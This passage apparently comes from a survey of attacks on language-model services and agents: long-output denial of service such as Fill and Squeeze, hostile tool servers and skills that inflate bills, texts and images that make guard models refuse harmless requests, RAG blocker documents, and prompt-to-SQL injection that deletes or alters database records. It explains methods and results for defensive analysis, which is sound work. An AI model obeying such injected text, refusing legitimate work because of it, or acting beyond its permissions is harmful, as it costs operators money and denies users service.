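Wang and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect. In 1,000 trials of plain-language prompts on Qwen3-8B, the answers were on average 11.8 times as long as the prompts. Such prompts cost 100 to 500 times less to produce than optimised ones. They contain no strange text, so a filter that looks for it does not catch them.

This looks at odds with the 2024 experiments, in which Gao and colleagues could not get answers averaging more than 2,000 tokens by asking for long ones. Li and colleagues also found in 2025 that posing hard questions worked on some models and failed on others. The wording of the tasks may explain part of the difference, since a pointless exercise may lack the natural end that a hard question has. The models have also changed. ThinkTrap failed on Llama 2 and other early models, which the paper attributes to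 their inability to write long answers. If Gao and colleagues are right that fine-tuning sets the limit on answer length, developers who train models to reason at length also make this attack easier. No experiment has yet compared the same requests on older and newer models to separate the two explanations.

### Whether long answers delay other tenants

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues argued that attacks of this kind mostly slow down the attacker's own requests. They ran Qwen3-8B on the 48-gigabyte card described earlier, with room for 16 requests in the running batch. Between half and three-quarters of the requests came from LoopLLM, an attack that traps a model in repetition. Honest users' time to first token rose by only about 3 to 5.7%, and their time per output token by about 7%. Continuous batching protected these users, which is consistent with the first of the three propositions.

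That is a serious objection to papers that infer harm to a service from the length of an answer, but the researchers' own main comparison limits it. In that comparison, on the same model and card, LoopLLM raised honest users' mean time to first token from 0.15 to 1.80 seconds, and the slowest 1% of requests waited about a minute or longer. The server also preempted requests 1,104 times, so the long answers had used up the spare memory that protection depends on.

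### Fill and Squeeze

Wang and colleagues designed the Fill and Squeeze attack to bring a server to this point and keep it there. The attacker first sends requests that produce long answers until the KV cache is nearly full, which causes head-of-line blocking. The attacker then switches to requests that produce shorter answers, which are enough to push memory over its limit and force repeated preemption.

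The attacker decides when to switch by timing the tokens in the answers to their own requests. They pause when memory is already over the limit so that the server does not preempt those requests.

The researchers used vLLM 0.11.2 to compare Fill and Squeeze with three older attacks. Engorgio uses optimised prompts that suppress the end-of-text marker, LoopLLM induces repetition, and ExtendAttack disguises parts of a request so that the model has to decode them step by step. Fill and Squeeze can use either plain-language prompts or ExtendAttack's. The table gives honest users' mean time to first token over five runs, with the attacker's cost per run in brackets.

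| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 s | 0.13 s | 0.08 s |
| Engorgio | 0.12 s ($1.18) | 0.13 s ($0.83) | 0.10 s ($1.17) |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 s ($0.80) | 3.46 s ($0.71) | 1.07 s ($1.06) |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 s ($0.92) | 10.55 s ($0.68) | 13.29 s ($0.85) |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain text | 11.05 s ($0.75) | 97.83 s ($0.67) | 5.31 s ($0.95) |
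| Fill and Squeeze, ExtendAttack | 35.95 s ($0.42) | 104.50 s ($0.46) | 16.08 s ($0.86) |

With plain text, the average delay grew about 75-fold on Qwen3-8B and more than 700-fold on Gemma3-12B. On Qwen3-8B, the slowest 1% of honest requests waited around 400 seconds or longer, which contributed at least 4 seconds to the 11-second average. On Gemma3-12B, the slowest 1% waited 168 seconds or longer. That threshold is less than twice the average, which suggests that long waits were common. A claims program that gives up after 30 seconds would often fail on such a server, and its retries would add to the load.

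Time per output token on Qwen3-8B also rose from 35 to 194 milliseconds, a factor of 5.6. A full cache alone should slow this card by less than a factor of three, so repeated preemption probably caused much of the rest.

Both stages and the pauses contribute to the effect. In further runs on Qwen3-8B, the complete attack produced a mean wait of 12.1 seconds. The mean wait was 3.6 seconds with the long requests alone, even though the server preempted requests three times as often, and 0.8 seconds without the pauses. The short requests alone cost $1.19 and had no effect because they never filled the cache.

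### Where the older attacks do as well

On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack alone delayed honest users by 13.29 seconds, against 5.31 for Fill and Squeeze with plain text, and it cost less. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to write out every step when a request looks unusual, which makes its answers long enough to fill the cache without careful timing. Combining the two attacks raised the delay only to 16.08 seconds, for a cent more. On reasoning tasks the gap was wider, with a delay of 10.99 seconds for ExtendAttack and 1.10 for Fill and Squeeze with plain text.

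On SGLang, the other serving program they tested, the older attacks did better overall. LoopLLM delayed users of Gemma3-12B by 267 seconds, Fill and Squeeze by 212, and even Engorgio by 201. SGLang sets aside space for up to 4,096 future tokens for each request it admits, so a modest number of requests can exhaust its budget before filling the actual memory. On Qwen3-8B, however, Fill and Squeeze caused a much longer delay than LoopLLM, 42 seconds against 13.

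The older attacks caused delays ranging from none to several minutes, depending on the model and the serving program, so the claim that they are "largely ineffective" against modern servers is too strong. Fill and Squeeze was more consistent and usually cheaper. But the comparison favored it, because it adapted to the state of the server while the older attacks sent prompts at fixed intervals.

The attack failed on Llama-3.1-8B. Honest users waited 127 milliseconds during the attack and 144 without it, although the attacker spent $3.73. This model tends to end its responses early, and the researchers limited its context to 8,192 tokens, so the cache never stayed full for long.

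The vulnerable servers ran on default settings. All tenants shared one cache without individual quotas, the scheduler admitted requests only from the front of the queue, and the attacker could see when each token arrived. Wang and colleagues also assume that an attacker can use several accounts if the provider limits each account.

The researchers also neutralised the attack by splitting the model across eight cards while keeping the attack's strength fixed. By the memory formula given earlier, eight such cards hold about 2.2 million tokens of Qwen3-8B's cache, roughly twelve times as many as one card. At $1.50 per million, an attacker could still buy that many output tokens for about $3.35. It would be harder to keep nearly 280 answers of 8,000 tokens in memory at once on a server that also finishes them sooner.

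Wang and colleagues worked with a company to test whether outsiders could estimate a real service's memory use. They passively observed, but did not attack, a production deployment of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their estimator placed memory use in the right range 77% of the time, compared with 87% in the laboratory. Accuracy fell to 68% when the company's gateway alternated between two copies of the model. Memory use can therefore be estimated outside the laboratory, but this estimator had learned from the deployment's own memory readings. Without those readings, an outsider would have to rent the same type of hardware, run the same model and hope that the two systems behave alike.

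### Output length, cost and other users' delay

Output length is the easiest effect to measure, since a researcher can count tokens on a commercial service without disturbing anyone. The count shows how one model responds to one prompt. Every attack that reaches the researcher's output limit gets the same score, so the result depends on that limit. Amplification factors do not solve this because their baselines differ. P-DoS's factor of 34 is relative to a model fine-tuned on clean examples, while ThinkTrap's factor of 205 is relative to its 20-token prompt. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) argues for standard tests that give every attack the same access and measure when the model stops.

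The dollar figures in the ThinkTrap and Fill and Squeeze experiments are what the attacker spends. In the claims pipeline, the insurer would pay about 2.5 cents for an answer of 16,384 tokens, whether or not the answer slowed the server for other tenants. Long answers can therefore cause denial of wallet even on a server where continuous batching prevents denial of service. But AutoDoS and ThinkTrap sent their prompts directly to the models, while an insurer's own instructions ask for a short record, which might keep the answer short.

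Delay to other users is the only evidence of denial of service, and researchers can measure it safely only on servers they control. The delay depends on free memory, queue rules and existing traffic at least as much as on the attacker's prompts. Engorgio was the most expensive attack in the comparison on Qwen3-8B, at $1.18 for 4,613 requests, but it did not make other users wait longer. Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack made them wait 36 seconds with 73 requests costing $0.42.

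## Experiments on agents whose tools drive up the bill

A cap on answer length limits what any of the attacks above can cost in one request, but it does much less to limit an agent's bill. Suppose the insurer's claims model becomes an agent that looks up repair prices at an outside service, and the insurer limits each answer to 500 tokens. If the service's response says that more prices are on the next page, the agent calls the service again, and that call counts as a new answer with its own 500-token limit. The earlier pages stay in the conversation and the provider bills for them again at every call, so the billed input grows according to the rebilling formula given earlier, however short the model's answers are.

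Zhang and colleagues, whose *Persistent Billable State* supplied that formula, tested the rebilling on GPT-5.5 with a three-page document search. When they added 400 tokens of padding to the first page only, each of the three later calls contained 404 to 407 extra tokens. When they padded every page, the excess grew from 404 to 812 and then 1,214. The model found the right document in all eight sessions, so a user would have had no reason to be suspicious of the answer. The test was tiny, though, and unexplained jumps in the token counts of two sessions left only one usable session with padding on every page.

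### A tool that withholds its result

Padding adds little to the bill unless the agent keeps calling the tool. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a hostile tool server that causes these repeated calls. The server uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, and differs from a normal server only in the text that the model reads. It reports that the request is still in progress and requests another call. Each call must include a long stretch of meaningless filler, and if the model abbreviates the filler, the server requests a retry. After the last step, the server returns the correct result.

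The researchers capped each answer at 16,384 tokens and allowed up to six tool calls, so the model could write up to 98,304 tokens in total without exceeding the cap. A search program refined the server's wording by making small edits, trying them on the target model and building on those that worked.

The experiments covered six models, including Llama 3.3, Mistral Large and Qwen3-32B, on 464 tasks from ToolBench and BFCL, two standard collections of tasks that require a tool. Under attack, the models wrote an average of more than 60,000 tokens per task in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and collection. With honest servers, the averages ranged from 87 to 1,298. Across the combinations, 76 to 96% of attacked tasks ended with both the extra calls and a correct answer. The models solved 84 to 100% of the tasks with honest servers.

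According to the abstract, the attack raises "per-query cost by up to 658×". That figure compares output tokens with and without the attack, as Zhang and colleagues correctly describe it. It comes from Mistral Large on BFCL, which wrote 57,255 tokens instead of 87 and was the only combination of model and benchmark to average fewer than 60,000 tokens under attack. The ratio depends heavily on how much a model normally writes. The longest average, 90,298 tokens from ByteDance's Seed-32B, was only 95 times normal because that model wrote 950 tokens per task without an attack.

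At the example prices used earlier, 57,255 output tokens cost about 8.6 cents. Zhou and colleagues leave input tokens out of their measure because output usually dominates the cost, but that may not hold here. If the model wrote the filler in six equal parts and the agent sent all of it back at each later call, the filler would add about 200,000 input tokens, or 10 cents, bringing the whole task to about 19 cents. A normal task that used 1,000 input tokens would cost about 0.06 cents, so the attack would raise the bill roughly 300-fold.

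The attack also slowed other work on the researchers' server, which had eight data-centre processors. The throughput of a legitimate workload running at the same time fell by 35% to 66%, measured in tokens per second. Peak KV cache use rose from typically less than 1% to between 35% and 74%. Since the cache never filled, head-of-line blocking is an unlikely cause. The slower steps that come with a fuller cache probably explain part of the loss.

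Two guard models and a prompt instructing the model to check its own behaviour each flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. The guard models screen for unsafe content, which doesn't include pointless filler.

### The same trick on a working assistant

Zhou and colleagues used a simulated agent with placeholder results and chose tasks that needed only one tool. Dong, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Clawdrain*, tried the technique on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that users run on their own computers and extend with downloadable "skills". They installed a hostile skill and asked the assistant, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the latest BBC headline.

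With the honest skill, the session's context reached about 28,000 tokens. Two successful attacks raised it to 125,000 and 190,000. The March 2026 version of the paper gives these as about 6 and 7 times the baseline, although 125,000 is only about 4.5 times 28,000. A third attack, with more filler and more steps, failed to return the headline but used the most tokens, about 249,000. The agent decided the skill was faulty and tried the honest skill, a web search and several other remedies, each of which lengthened the session. This took more than 11 minutes, compared with less than two for the successful attack that reached 190,000 tokens.

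During that successful attack, the agent twice made mistakes in the filler and then wrote a one-line program to produce it, which cut its output per call from about 1,000 tokens to about 30. An agent that can use only the hostile tool cannot do this, and Dong and colleagues cite that difference as one reason why their ratios are so far below 658. The other reason they give is that they asked for less filler.

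The baselines also differ. Dong and colleagues divide by 28,000 tokens of context, and Zhou and colleagues by as few as 87 tokens of output. The successful attacks on OpenClaw raised output from 425 tokens to about 14,000, or 33-fold. In the March version, the researchers describe one run of each attack and give no cost in dollars.

Whether the user notices depends on the interface. In a chat window, OpenClaw shows each tool call with its filler. In a terminal, the user sees only the agent's progress messages, and a scheduled task may show nothing.

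### Large ratios and small bills

In the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, one session's total input reached 14,293 times the input of its first call, the highest ratio in this literature. They ran 243 sessions on six model families, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. In most of the attacks, the attacker has taken over a tool that the operator already uses and controls only its replies. Some replies combine padding with a request for another call. Others start small and grow, or contain requests for long analyses.

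The first call contains little more than the task and the operator's instructions, so any session with many calls has a high ratio. Honest sessions in five of the six families had median ratios between 24 and 55, and one honest session reached 209.

The ratio of a session's total input to its first call depends heavily on the length of the starting prompt. Suppose an agent makes 25 calls and each tool reply adds 1,000 tokens to every later call. If the first call contains 20 tokens, total input is 300,500 tokens, about 15,000 times the first call. If the operator's instructions bring the first call to 2,000 tokens, total input is 350,000 tokens, or 175 times the first call. The second session costs more even though its ratio is about 86 times smaller.

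Zhang and colleagues could calculate the cost, at list prices, of 69 attack sessions and nine honest ones, including a few sessions on additional models. Of the attack sessions, 51 cost more than $0.10, the amount at which the researchers' medium spending limit would stop an agent. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40, and the most expensive honest one cost $0.025. But the honest sessions in this comparison had a different task, so some of the gap may be due to the task rather than the attack.

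A separate experiment removed that difference. The attacked and honest sessions both completed the same four-turn workflow with four tool calls, and the costs included the providers' discounts for recently processed text. Padding every reply raised the mean cost by 25% at Groq and 31% at Mistral. Replies that started small and grew later did not change the cost at Mistral and lowered it by 12% at Groq.

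| Measure | Attack | Baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens, most extreme session | All calls | The same session's first call | 14,293 |
| List price, dearest session | $3.40 | $0.025 for the dearest honest session | 136 |
| List price, median session | $0.72 | $0.014 for the median honest session | 51 |
| Mean cost with discounts, four-turn workflow | Padding in every reply, at Mistral | Honest replies in the same workflow | 1.31 |

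The four-turn workflow fixes the number of calls, and extra calls account for most of the cost. In the main experiment, input ratios rose closely with the number of turns in a session. The simplest attack failed on Llama 3.3 because the model didn't keep making calls. All nine sessions ended within two turns, and their median ratio was 40, slightly below the honest median of 42.

The 31% is therefore the relevant figure for an operator whose agent always stops after four calls. If an agent may continue much longer, the $3.40 is more relevant, but it is not an upper limit because it partly depends on when the researchers stopped their sessions. Their records for those runs do not include the turn limits.

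Even the median attack could be expensive for a busy pipeline. If a compromised price service made every insurance claim cost $0.72 to process, a thousand claims would cost about $715, compared with about $13 for the thousand emails in the earlier example that each drew an 8,000-token answer. The attacker would not have to send any emails, because the insurer's own agent would contact the compromised service whenever an honest customer made a claim.

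### Keeping, deleting or compressing old replies

An obvious remedy is to remove old tool replies from the conversation. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks, each with three tool steps, using one model at Groq and another at Mistral. One version of the agent kept every reply in full. Another replaced earlier replies with short markers of their source. A third replaced them with summaries of the facts, which ordinary code produced without calling a model.

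In the first set of runs, each reply repeated the facts gathered so far, so the agent didn't need the older replies. Keeping everything cost 22% more than deletion at Groq and 36% more at Mistral, and 21% and 30% more than compression. The median difference was only about a hundredth of a cent per session, but these sessions were very short, and the savings should increase with the number of calls.

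In the second set, each step returned a record that the agent needed later. With deletion, the agent solved only 2 of 12 tasks at each provider. With compression it solved 10 at one provider and 11 at the other, and with the full history it solved at least 10 at each. The tasks suited compression, however, because they were small exercises such as adding or sorting numbers, and the code could pick out the necessary facts exactly. A program that summarises repair estimates from hundreds of garages could not identify the details that will matter as reliably.

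*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports a less favourable result for agents that analyse data. When the full history exceeded 60,000 tokens per call, compressing it halved the tokens but lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Some models fetched results again after compression had dropped them, and compression led the weaker groups of models into long, repetitive runs. This is a problem for a defence against runaway agents, because the attacker wants repeated calls. The study also cites earlier work in which summaries written by a model gave no better accuracy than dropping old tool replies. Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the disagreement, because Zhang and colleagues built their second set so that the agent needed every record.

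Compression makes each call cheaper but does not stop an agent from making more calls, so Zhang and colleagues combine it with limits on prompt size, growth, tool calls and spending.

### When the agent's own machine fills up

An agent also uses memory and disk space on the computer that runs it, and these can run out even when the token bill is modest. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, Luo, Dai and colleagues looked for flaws that let this happen in 20 popular open-source agents. Their attacker is an ordinary user who types requests into the agent's web page.

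The program AgentDoS first analyses an agent's source code to find where the agent stores data and when it deletes them. It then has a model write plausible requests, such as a request to download a file, and measures how much memory or disk space each one uses. It revises the most demanding requests until the agent stops responding. AgentDoS found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of the 20 agents tested. Fifteen of the flaws, all in AutoGPT, AgentScope or SuperAGI, have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

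One of the flaws shows again how a limit on a single step can fail to limit the total. A 30-second timeout kept each download to about 300 megabytes, but the agent never deleted the files, and a user could start any number of new sessions. Filling a 10-gigabyte disk would take 34 such downloads, and a bigger disk would take longer to fill. Luo and colleagues deliberately tested every agent on the smallest permitted hardware, and they used a 10-gigabyte disk for agents with no stated minimum.

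AutoGPT's developers have since limited downloads to 100 megabytes per file and 1 gigabyte per working directory, and the program now deletes that directory when a task ends. Developers told the researchers that such limits are hard to set, because an agent may legitimately need dozens of papers for a literature review and nobody can predict which files it will use again. Deleting old tool replies is difficult for the same reason.

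The 36 flaws should not be counted as evidence on token costs. Luo and colleagues think attacks on the model itself are unlikely to make an agent unavailable to other users, because most agents rent their models from large providers that isolate customers from one another. Zhou and colleagues slowed other users' work, but on a server they ran without a commercial provider's protections.

### How often such attacks occur

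All these experiments start after the attacker has gained control of a tool or skill that the agent can use. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent will call the tool, and Zhou and colleagues discarded tasks on which the agent tended not to call it. Dong and colleagues installed the hostile skill themselves and did not check whether any of the more than 5,700 third-party skills then in OpenClaw's public registry behaved like it.

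The percentages in these studies describe the researchers' own sessions. The 51 expensive sessions out of 69 don't mean that three-quarters of agents are at risk, because the researchers chose the models, the attacks and the number of repetitions. Luo and colleagues chose popular agents with a web interface, which their attack requires, so their result of 16 in 20 may not hold for agents that only a company's own staff can reach.

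Runaway bills also happen without attackers. Dong and colleagues mention OpenClaw users' reports of badly configured automatic tasks using 5.7 million tokens overnight. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from public bug reports on 21 agent projects between 2023 and 2026, including retry loops that ran up thousands of dollars before anyone noticed. Khan searched specifically for overruns and had no access to reports from closed commercial platforms, so the cases show that overruns recur but not how often.

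Khan sorts the cases by what went wrong in the software, such as a missing spending limit, not by whether anyone intended the overrun. An operator might not be able to tell from the bill alone whether an overrun was deliberate, because a faulty tool that keeps triggering calls would leave much the same record of repeated calls and growing input as a malicious one.

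## Experiments that make a model refuse legitimate work

The attacks described so far make a server or an agent do too much work. An attacker can also stop a pipeline with very little computation, by making the model or its guard model refuse a valid request. The insurer's database program can't store a refusal as a claim record, so it waits, tries again or takes its error path. An operator who watches only load and delay would see nothing wrong, because the server stays healthy and a refusal is short, so it often arrives sooner than a real answer. By contrast, the attack in *From Shield to Target* (2026) draws a guard model into long reasoning, which uses heavy computation and leaves too little for other agents that share the guard.

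### Short texts that set off a guard model

A guard model can err by passing a harmful request or by blocking a harmless one. Most research on attacks concerns the first kind of error. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tried to make guard models block other people's harmless requests.

Their attacker first has to get some text into those requests. Many client programs wrap each request in a stored template, so anyone who can alter the template file through a software flaw can add text to every later request. An attacker can also publish a hostile template and wait for users to copy it. If an agent adds the contents of a file to the model's input, an attacker who controls the file can insert text there. This is the easiest route into the claims pipeline, as in the earlier example of the garage's repair estimates.

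A search program finds the text by starting from a plainly harmful request that the guard should block. It then replaces and deletes pieces, keeping versions that still trigger the guard but are shorter and harder to recognise as harmful. The stronger form of the search uses the guard's internal weights, which Meta publishes for its Llama Guard models, while the weaker form only sends requests and reads the replies. The experiments tested the resulting text on harmless general questions, programming tasks, mathematics, logic and reading comprehension.

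| Safeguard | Attacker's access | Blocked, text at the end | Blocked, text at a random place | Average length at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Weights | 96.3% | 53.5% | 42 characters |
| Llama Guard 2 | Weights | 97.2% | 79.6% | 35 characters |
| Llama Guard 3 | Weights | 98.8% | 83.5% | 40 characters |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Weights | 99.9% | 94.3% | 28 characters |
| Llama Guard 3 | Replies only | 85.1% | 51.3% | 12 characters |
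| GPT-3.5 | Replies only | 52.7% | 15.5% | 14 characters |
| GPT-4o | Replies only | 15.5% | 12.0% | 16 characters |

A filter for suspicious words would not have helped much. When the researchers allowed only English words and banned a list of toxic ones, the attack text grew to 49 characters but still blocked 97.6% of requests to Llama Guard 3. The text's position and the request's length mattered more, and the attack worked best at a fixed place in a short request. A garage's estimate may sit in the middle of a long email, so the garage should expect a lower block rate than the headline figure.

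Texts tuned on Llama Guard 3 also blocked 65.8% of requests to Llama Guard 2, but only 0.7% of those to GPT-4o. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that reasoning protects models like GPT-4o, but this is doubtful because GPT-4o has no separate reasoning stage. The comparison is also uneven, because Llama Guard is a stand-alone classifier, while the GPT tests measured how often a general model itself refused. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe current models.

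Poisoned training data also caused refusals. After fine-tuning on 20 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of requests that contained an innocuous trigger sentence, and GPT-4o refused 12.5%.

The researchers also tried two existing defences against jailbreaks. Both lowered the attack's success rate but left the guard catching fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocking more than 10% of harmless ones. Inspecting the template has fewer drawbacks. In a demonstration on AnythingLLM, a program for building such applications, one hostile phrase in the template made nearly every mathematics question fail, and deleting the phrase would have stopped the attack.

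### Photographs that raise false alarms

Claims often include photographs, and guard models that read images have the same weakness. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who posts altered pictures of ordinary scenes online. People download the pictures and use them in legitimate requests, which the guard then blocks. In the claims pipeline, a garage that photographs damage for its customers could supply such pictures directly.

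The attacker does not know what request will accompany a picture. Earlier methods tuned a picture against a list of sample requests, and the picture often failed with other requests. Shi and colleagues instead targeted the list of numbers that a guard model uses to represent a picture's content. Their program adjusts the pixels until this list resembles those of many unsafe pictures at once, and it uses sample requests only to check that the guard responds. No colour value changes by more than 16 steps on a scale of 255.

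The researchers altered harmless pictures from two public collections and tested them on four guard models, paired with requests that the program had never seen. The guards flagged 75.6 to 85.9% of these combinations as unsafe, compared with at most 0.4% for the original pictures. When the permitted change was halved, they still flagged 70.4 to 80.6%. The attacker could also choose the label. On Llama Guard 3 Vision, about 80% of attempts produced the intended one, either violent crime or sex-related crime. For an insurer that reports such labels to an investigator, a false alarm could do more harm than a delay.

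When the researchers tried pictures made for one guard on the other three, success fell to between 0.7 and 3.7%. They present this poor transfer as an advantage for a company that wants to disrupt a rival without disturbing its own service. For most attackers it is an obstacle, because they must know which guard the victim uses and have its weights.

Routine image processing offers only partial protection. On Llama Guard 3 Vision, with the smaller pixel change, compression lowered the attack's success rate from 78.4% to 71.2%. A simple smoothing filter, the most effective of the three treatments, lowered it to 61.4%. Shi and colleagues call the alterations imperceptible, but their evidence is sample pictures and a computed similarity score, which is weaker than a test with viewers.

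### One document that blocks one question

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds the few documents closest in meaning to a question and the model answers from them. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that an attacker can stop the model from answering a chosen question by adding one "blocker" document to the database. The other documents still contain the answer, and the search still finds most of them.

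Suppose the insurer's system searches customer reviews and asks whether a garage has inflated estimates before. A dishonest garage could post a review that makes the model reply that it lacks information. A fact check might catch a false answer but not a refusal, which contains no facts to check. The attacker has to know the exact question, but that is not much to assume when the pipeline asks the same question about every claim.

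The blocker document begins with the question it targets, so the search component almost always finds it. Another 50 tokens make the system refuse to answer. In each round, the attacker's program tries 32 alternatives for one of these tokens and keeps the one that brings the system's reply closest to a chosen refusal. This took 160 rounds on average, or more than 5,000 queries to the victim's system for a single blocker. An attentive operator would have a good chance of noticing so many queries, each with a slightly different document in the database.

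Shafran and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families on 100 questions from each of two large collections. The blockers stopped the system from answering 28 to 73% of the questions it had previously answered. A simple instruction to ignore the other documents stopped up to 90% in some settings but less than 10% in others. Blockers made for one open model worked at most 13% of the time on larger or commercial models. Blockers tuned directly against commercial models stopped one of ten questions on GPT-4o and three of ten on both GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ten questions are too few to rank those models.

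Llama 2, which public benchmarks rated among the safest of these models, was also among the easiest to block. That makes sense if safety training teaches a model to decline when in doubt, but the main ranking compares only three models.

Several defences worked against these first blockers:

- The random-looking tokens scored far higher than normal text on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, so a filter could detect them.
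- Rewording the question cut success to between 2 and 16%, but the system then failed on 5 to 14% of the questions it had answered before. It also gained answers to some it had missed.
- Retrieving ten documents instead of three lowered success from 72 to 26% on one Vicuna model but only from 60 to 51% on a Llama 2 model.
- SecAlign, a training method against prompt injection, reduced success to 20% or less. An earlier method called StruQ made the blockers more effective in eight of nine comparisons.

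### What later blockers changed

Later attacks required much less effort and telltale text. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) planted a plainly harmful request in the database, with wording that directs the model's attention to it. The model's safety training then makes it refuse, so the attacker never has to query the victim's system. If the attacker knows the search component, one text can block several questions.

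Across eight models, the results depended heavily on the questions. With one planted text per question, the attack stopped GPT-4 from answering 79% of questions in one collection but about 25% in the other two. Even without an attack, the system had failed on 43% of questions in the first collection, compared with 13% in the others. The attack results exclude those failures, but the system may still have been closer to refusing the first collection's remaining questions before the attack.

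*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) builds a blocker on a stand-in system and transfers it to an unknown target. The paper says the transfer works because different developers now train their models to avoid similar topics.

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that is harder to notice than a refusal, in which the model gives a fluent answer that discusses the question but commits to nothing. The hostile documents describe invented disagreements between sources. On three older open models, 80 to 98% of answers became useless, while fewer than 15% were outright refusals. The defences that had worked in 2024 mostly failed. In one collection, a perplexity filter distinguished hostile documents from honest ones barely better than chance, and rewording the questions lowered the attack's success rate only from 97 to 91%. Another model scored the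 usefulness of the answers, though the researchers checked its scores against human ratings.

Agents can encounter hostile text in any tool reply. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that telling an agent to put caution first backfires, especially in models that otherwise resist the attack. It proposes a defence that accounts for the source of each piece of text. Refusals also do more damage in long tasks, because later steps depend on earlier ones. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that agents' false refusals begin on harmless tasks, before any attack, and cascade towards total failure.

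### Ordinary false alarms

Guard models also block harmless requests when nobody is attacking them. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), Zhang, Guan and colleagues report an August 2026 test on 100 ordinary harmless requests. WildGuard blocked 13, Llama Guard 3 blocked one, and GuardReasoner-VL, which also reads images, blocked 14. On harmless requests that benchmark designers had chosen because they look suspicious, the figures were 78, 10 and 76, in the same order. The researchers do not present these as general rates, and insurance emails may produce fewer false alarms.

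An attack is easier to spot when the guard ordinarily blocks few claims. If the insurer receives 1,000 claims a day and WildGuard blocks 13% of them, the daily count is about 130. A count of 150 would occur by chance about once a month, so an operator could easily mistake 20 deliberate false alarms for ordinary variation. If the guard normally blocks only ten claims a day, the same 20 false alarms would raise the count to 30, which is almost certainly not chance. Counting blocks separately for each garage would help in both cases, because a hostile template affects nearly all of one garage's claims and none of its competitors'.

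The operator also has to know whether the guard or the model refused. Zhang, Guan and colleagues separated the two by searching for the fixed message that a guard returns in place of the model's answer. Their test requests were harmful, so most of the refusals they counted were justified. When WildGuard received disguised requests as an attacker would send them, it produced 41 to 45% of all refusals, and the model produced the rest. WildGuard's share was zero when the harmful text appeared only in an image, because WildGuard cannot read images. Its share was 99% when the test gave it the undisguised request, which no guard in real use would receive.

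An insurer could run the same count on its own logs. If most unexpected refusals come from the model, replacing the guard will not fix them.

### One refused claim under three designs

Suppose the customer with the dented door attaches an estimate from the hostile garage, and the guard model blocks the claim.

If the pipeline retries, it will probably get the same result. Zhang, Guan and colleagues note that a guard's verdict in their setup depends only on its input, so an identical request fails again. The client library does not resend the request, because a refusal is a normal reply rather than a server error. The mail queue and the claims program can still retry, with up to three attempts each, or nine in total. Even if the model itself refuses and the insurer pays for 1,500 input tokens every time, the nine attempts cost about 0.7 cents, but the customer still has no decision. If the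 queue returns the claim to the front each time, the claims behind it wait too. A retry is more likely to succeed if the program changes the input, for example by sending the email without the estimate.

Dropping the claim keeps the queue moving, but the customer may hear nothing until they complain. A program that treats a missing recommendation as "refuse" would reject the claim because of the guard's false alarm. If the blocked request was only a check on the garage's record, a pipeline that fails open would pay without the check, which is what a dishonest garage wants.

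Sending the claim to a person gives the customer the best chance of a correct decision, but it shifts work from the server to the staff. If a clerk needs ten minutes per claim and costs $30 an hour, each refusal costs the insurer $5, almost 400 times the 1.3 cents for an answer stretched to 8,000 tokens. A hundred junk emails that trigger the guard would occupy a clerk for about 17 hours and cost the sender almost nothing.

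A noncommittal answer might not trigger any of these error paths. The insurer's model can recommend that a clerk review the case, so a model given invented contradictions could choose that option and return a valid record. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues tested only question answering and left structured data for later work, so how often this would happen is unknown.

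## Experiments in which other software acts on manipulated output

In these attacks, an attacker puts text where the model will read it, such as an email, a document or a database record. The model then writes a query, part of a web page, a command or a verdict, and other software acts on it. That software uses the application's own permissions, so it can do things that the attacker cannot. At the insurer, for example, a program reads the model's recommendation and requests the payment, so an injected recommendation to pay can cost the insurer the whole claim, while a needless referral to a clerk costs about $5.

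Even before language models, hostile text could make databases, browsers and command interpreters do harm. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes language models as a possible new source of untrusted input for these programs. The experiments below differ mainly in what the model writes and which program acts on it.

### Plain questions that become database queries

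LangChain, a popular framework for building applications around models, lets people ask questions of a database in plain language. It sends the model the user's question and a description of the tables. The model writes a query in SQL, the standard database language. LangChain runs the query, and the model turns the results into an answer. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, tested this design on a job website they built. The site's chatbot used GPT-3.5, and its database connection allowed any operation on any table.

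The researchers ran each attack 30 times. A later version of the study, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), reports the same success rates from 20 runs.

| Result of the attack | Where the attacker put the text | Chatbot with one query per question | Agent with several queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a table | Chat window | 100% | 100% |
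| Alters another user's record | Chat window | 100% | 100% |
| Reads the whole table of users | Chat window | 100% | 100% |
| Deletes a table despite an instruction never to change data | Chat window | 100% | 100% |
| Reads another user's data despite an instruction against it | Chat window | 100% | 100% |
| Tells other users that there are no jobs | Stored job advertisement | 100% | 60% |
| Changes another user's email address | Stored job advertisement | Not possible | 100% |

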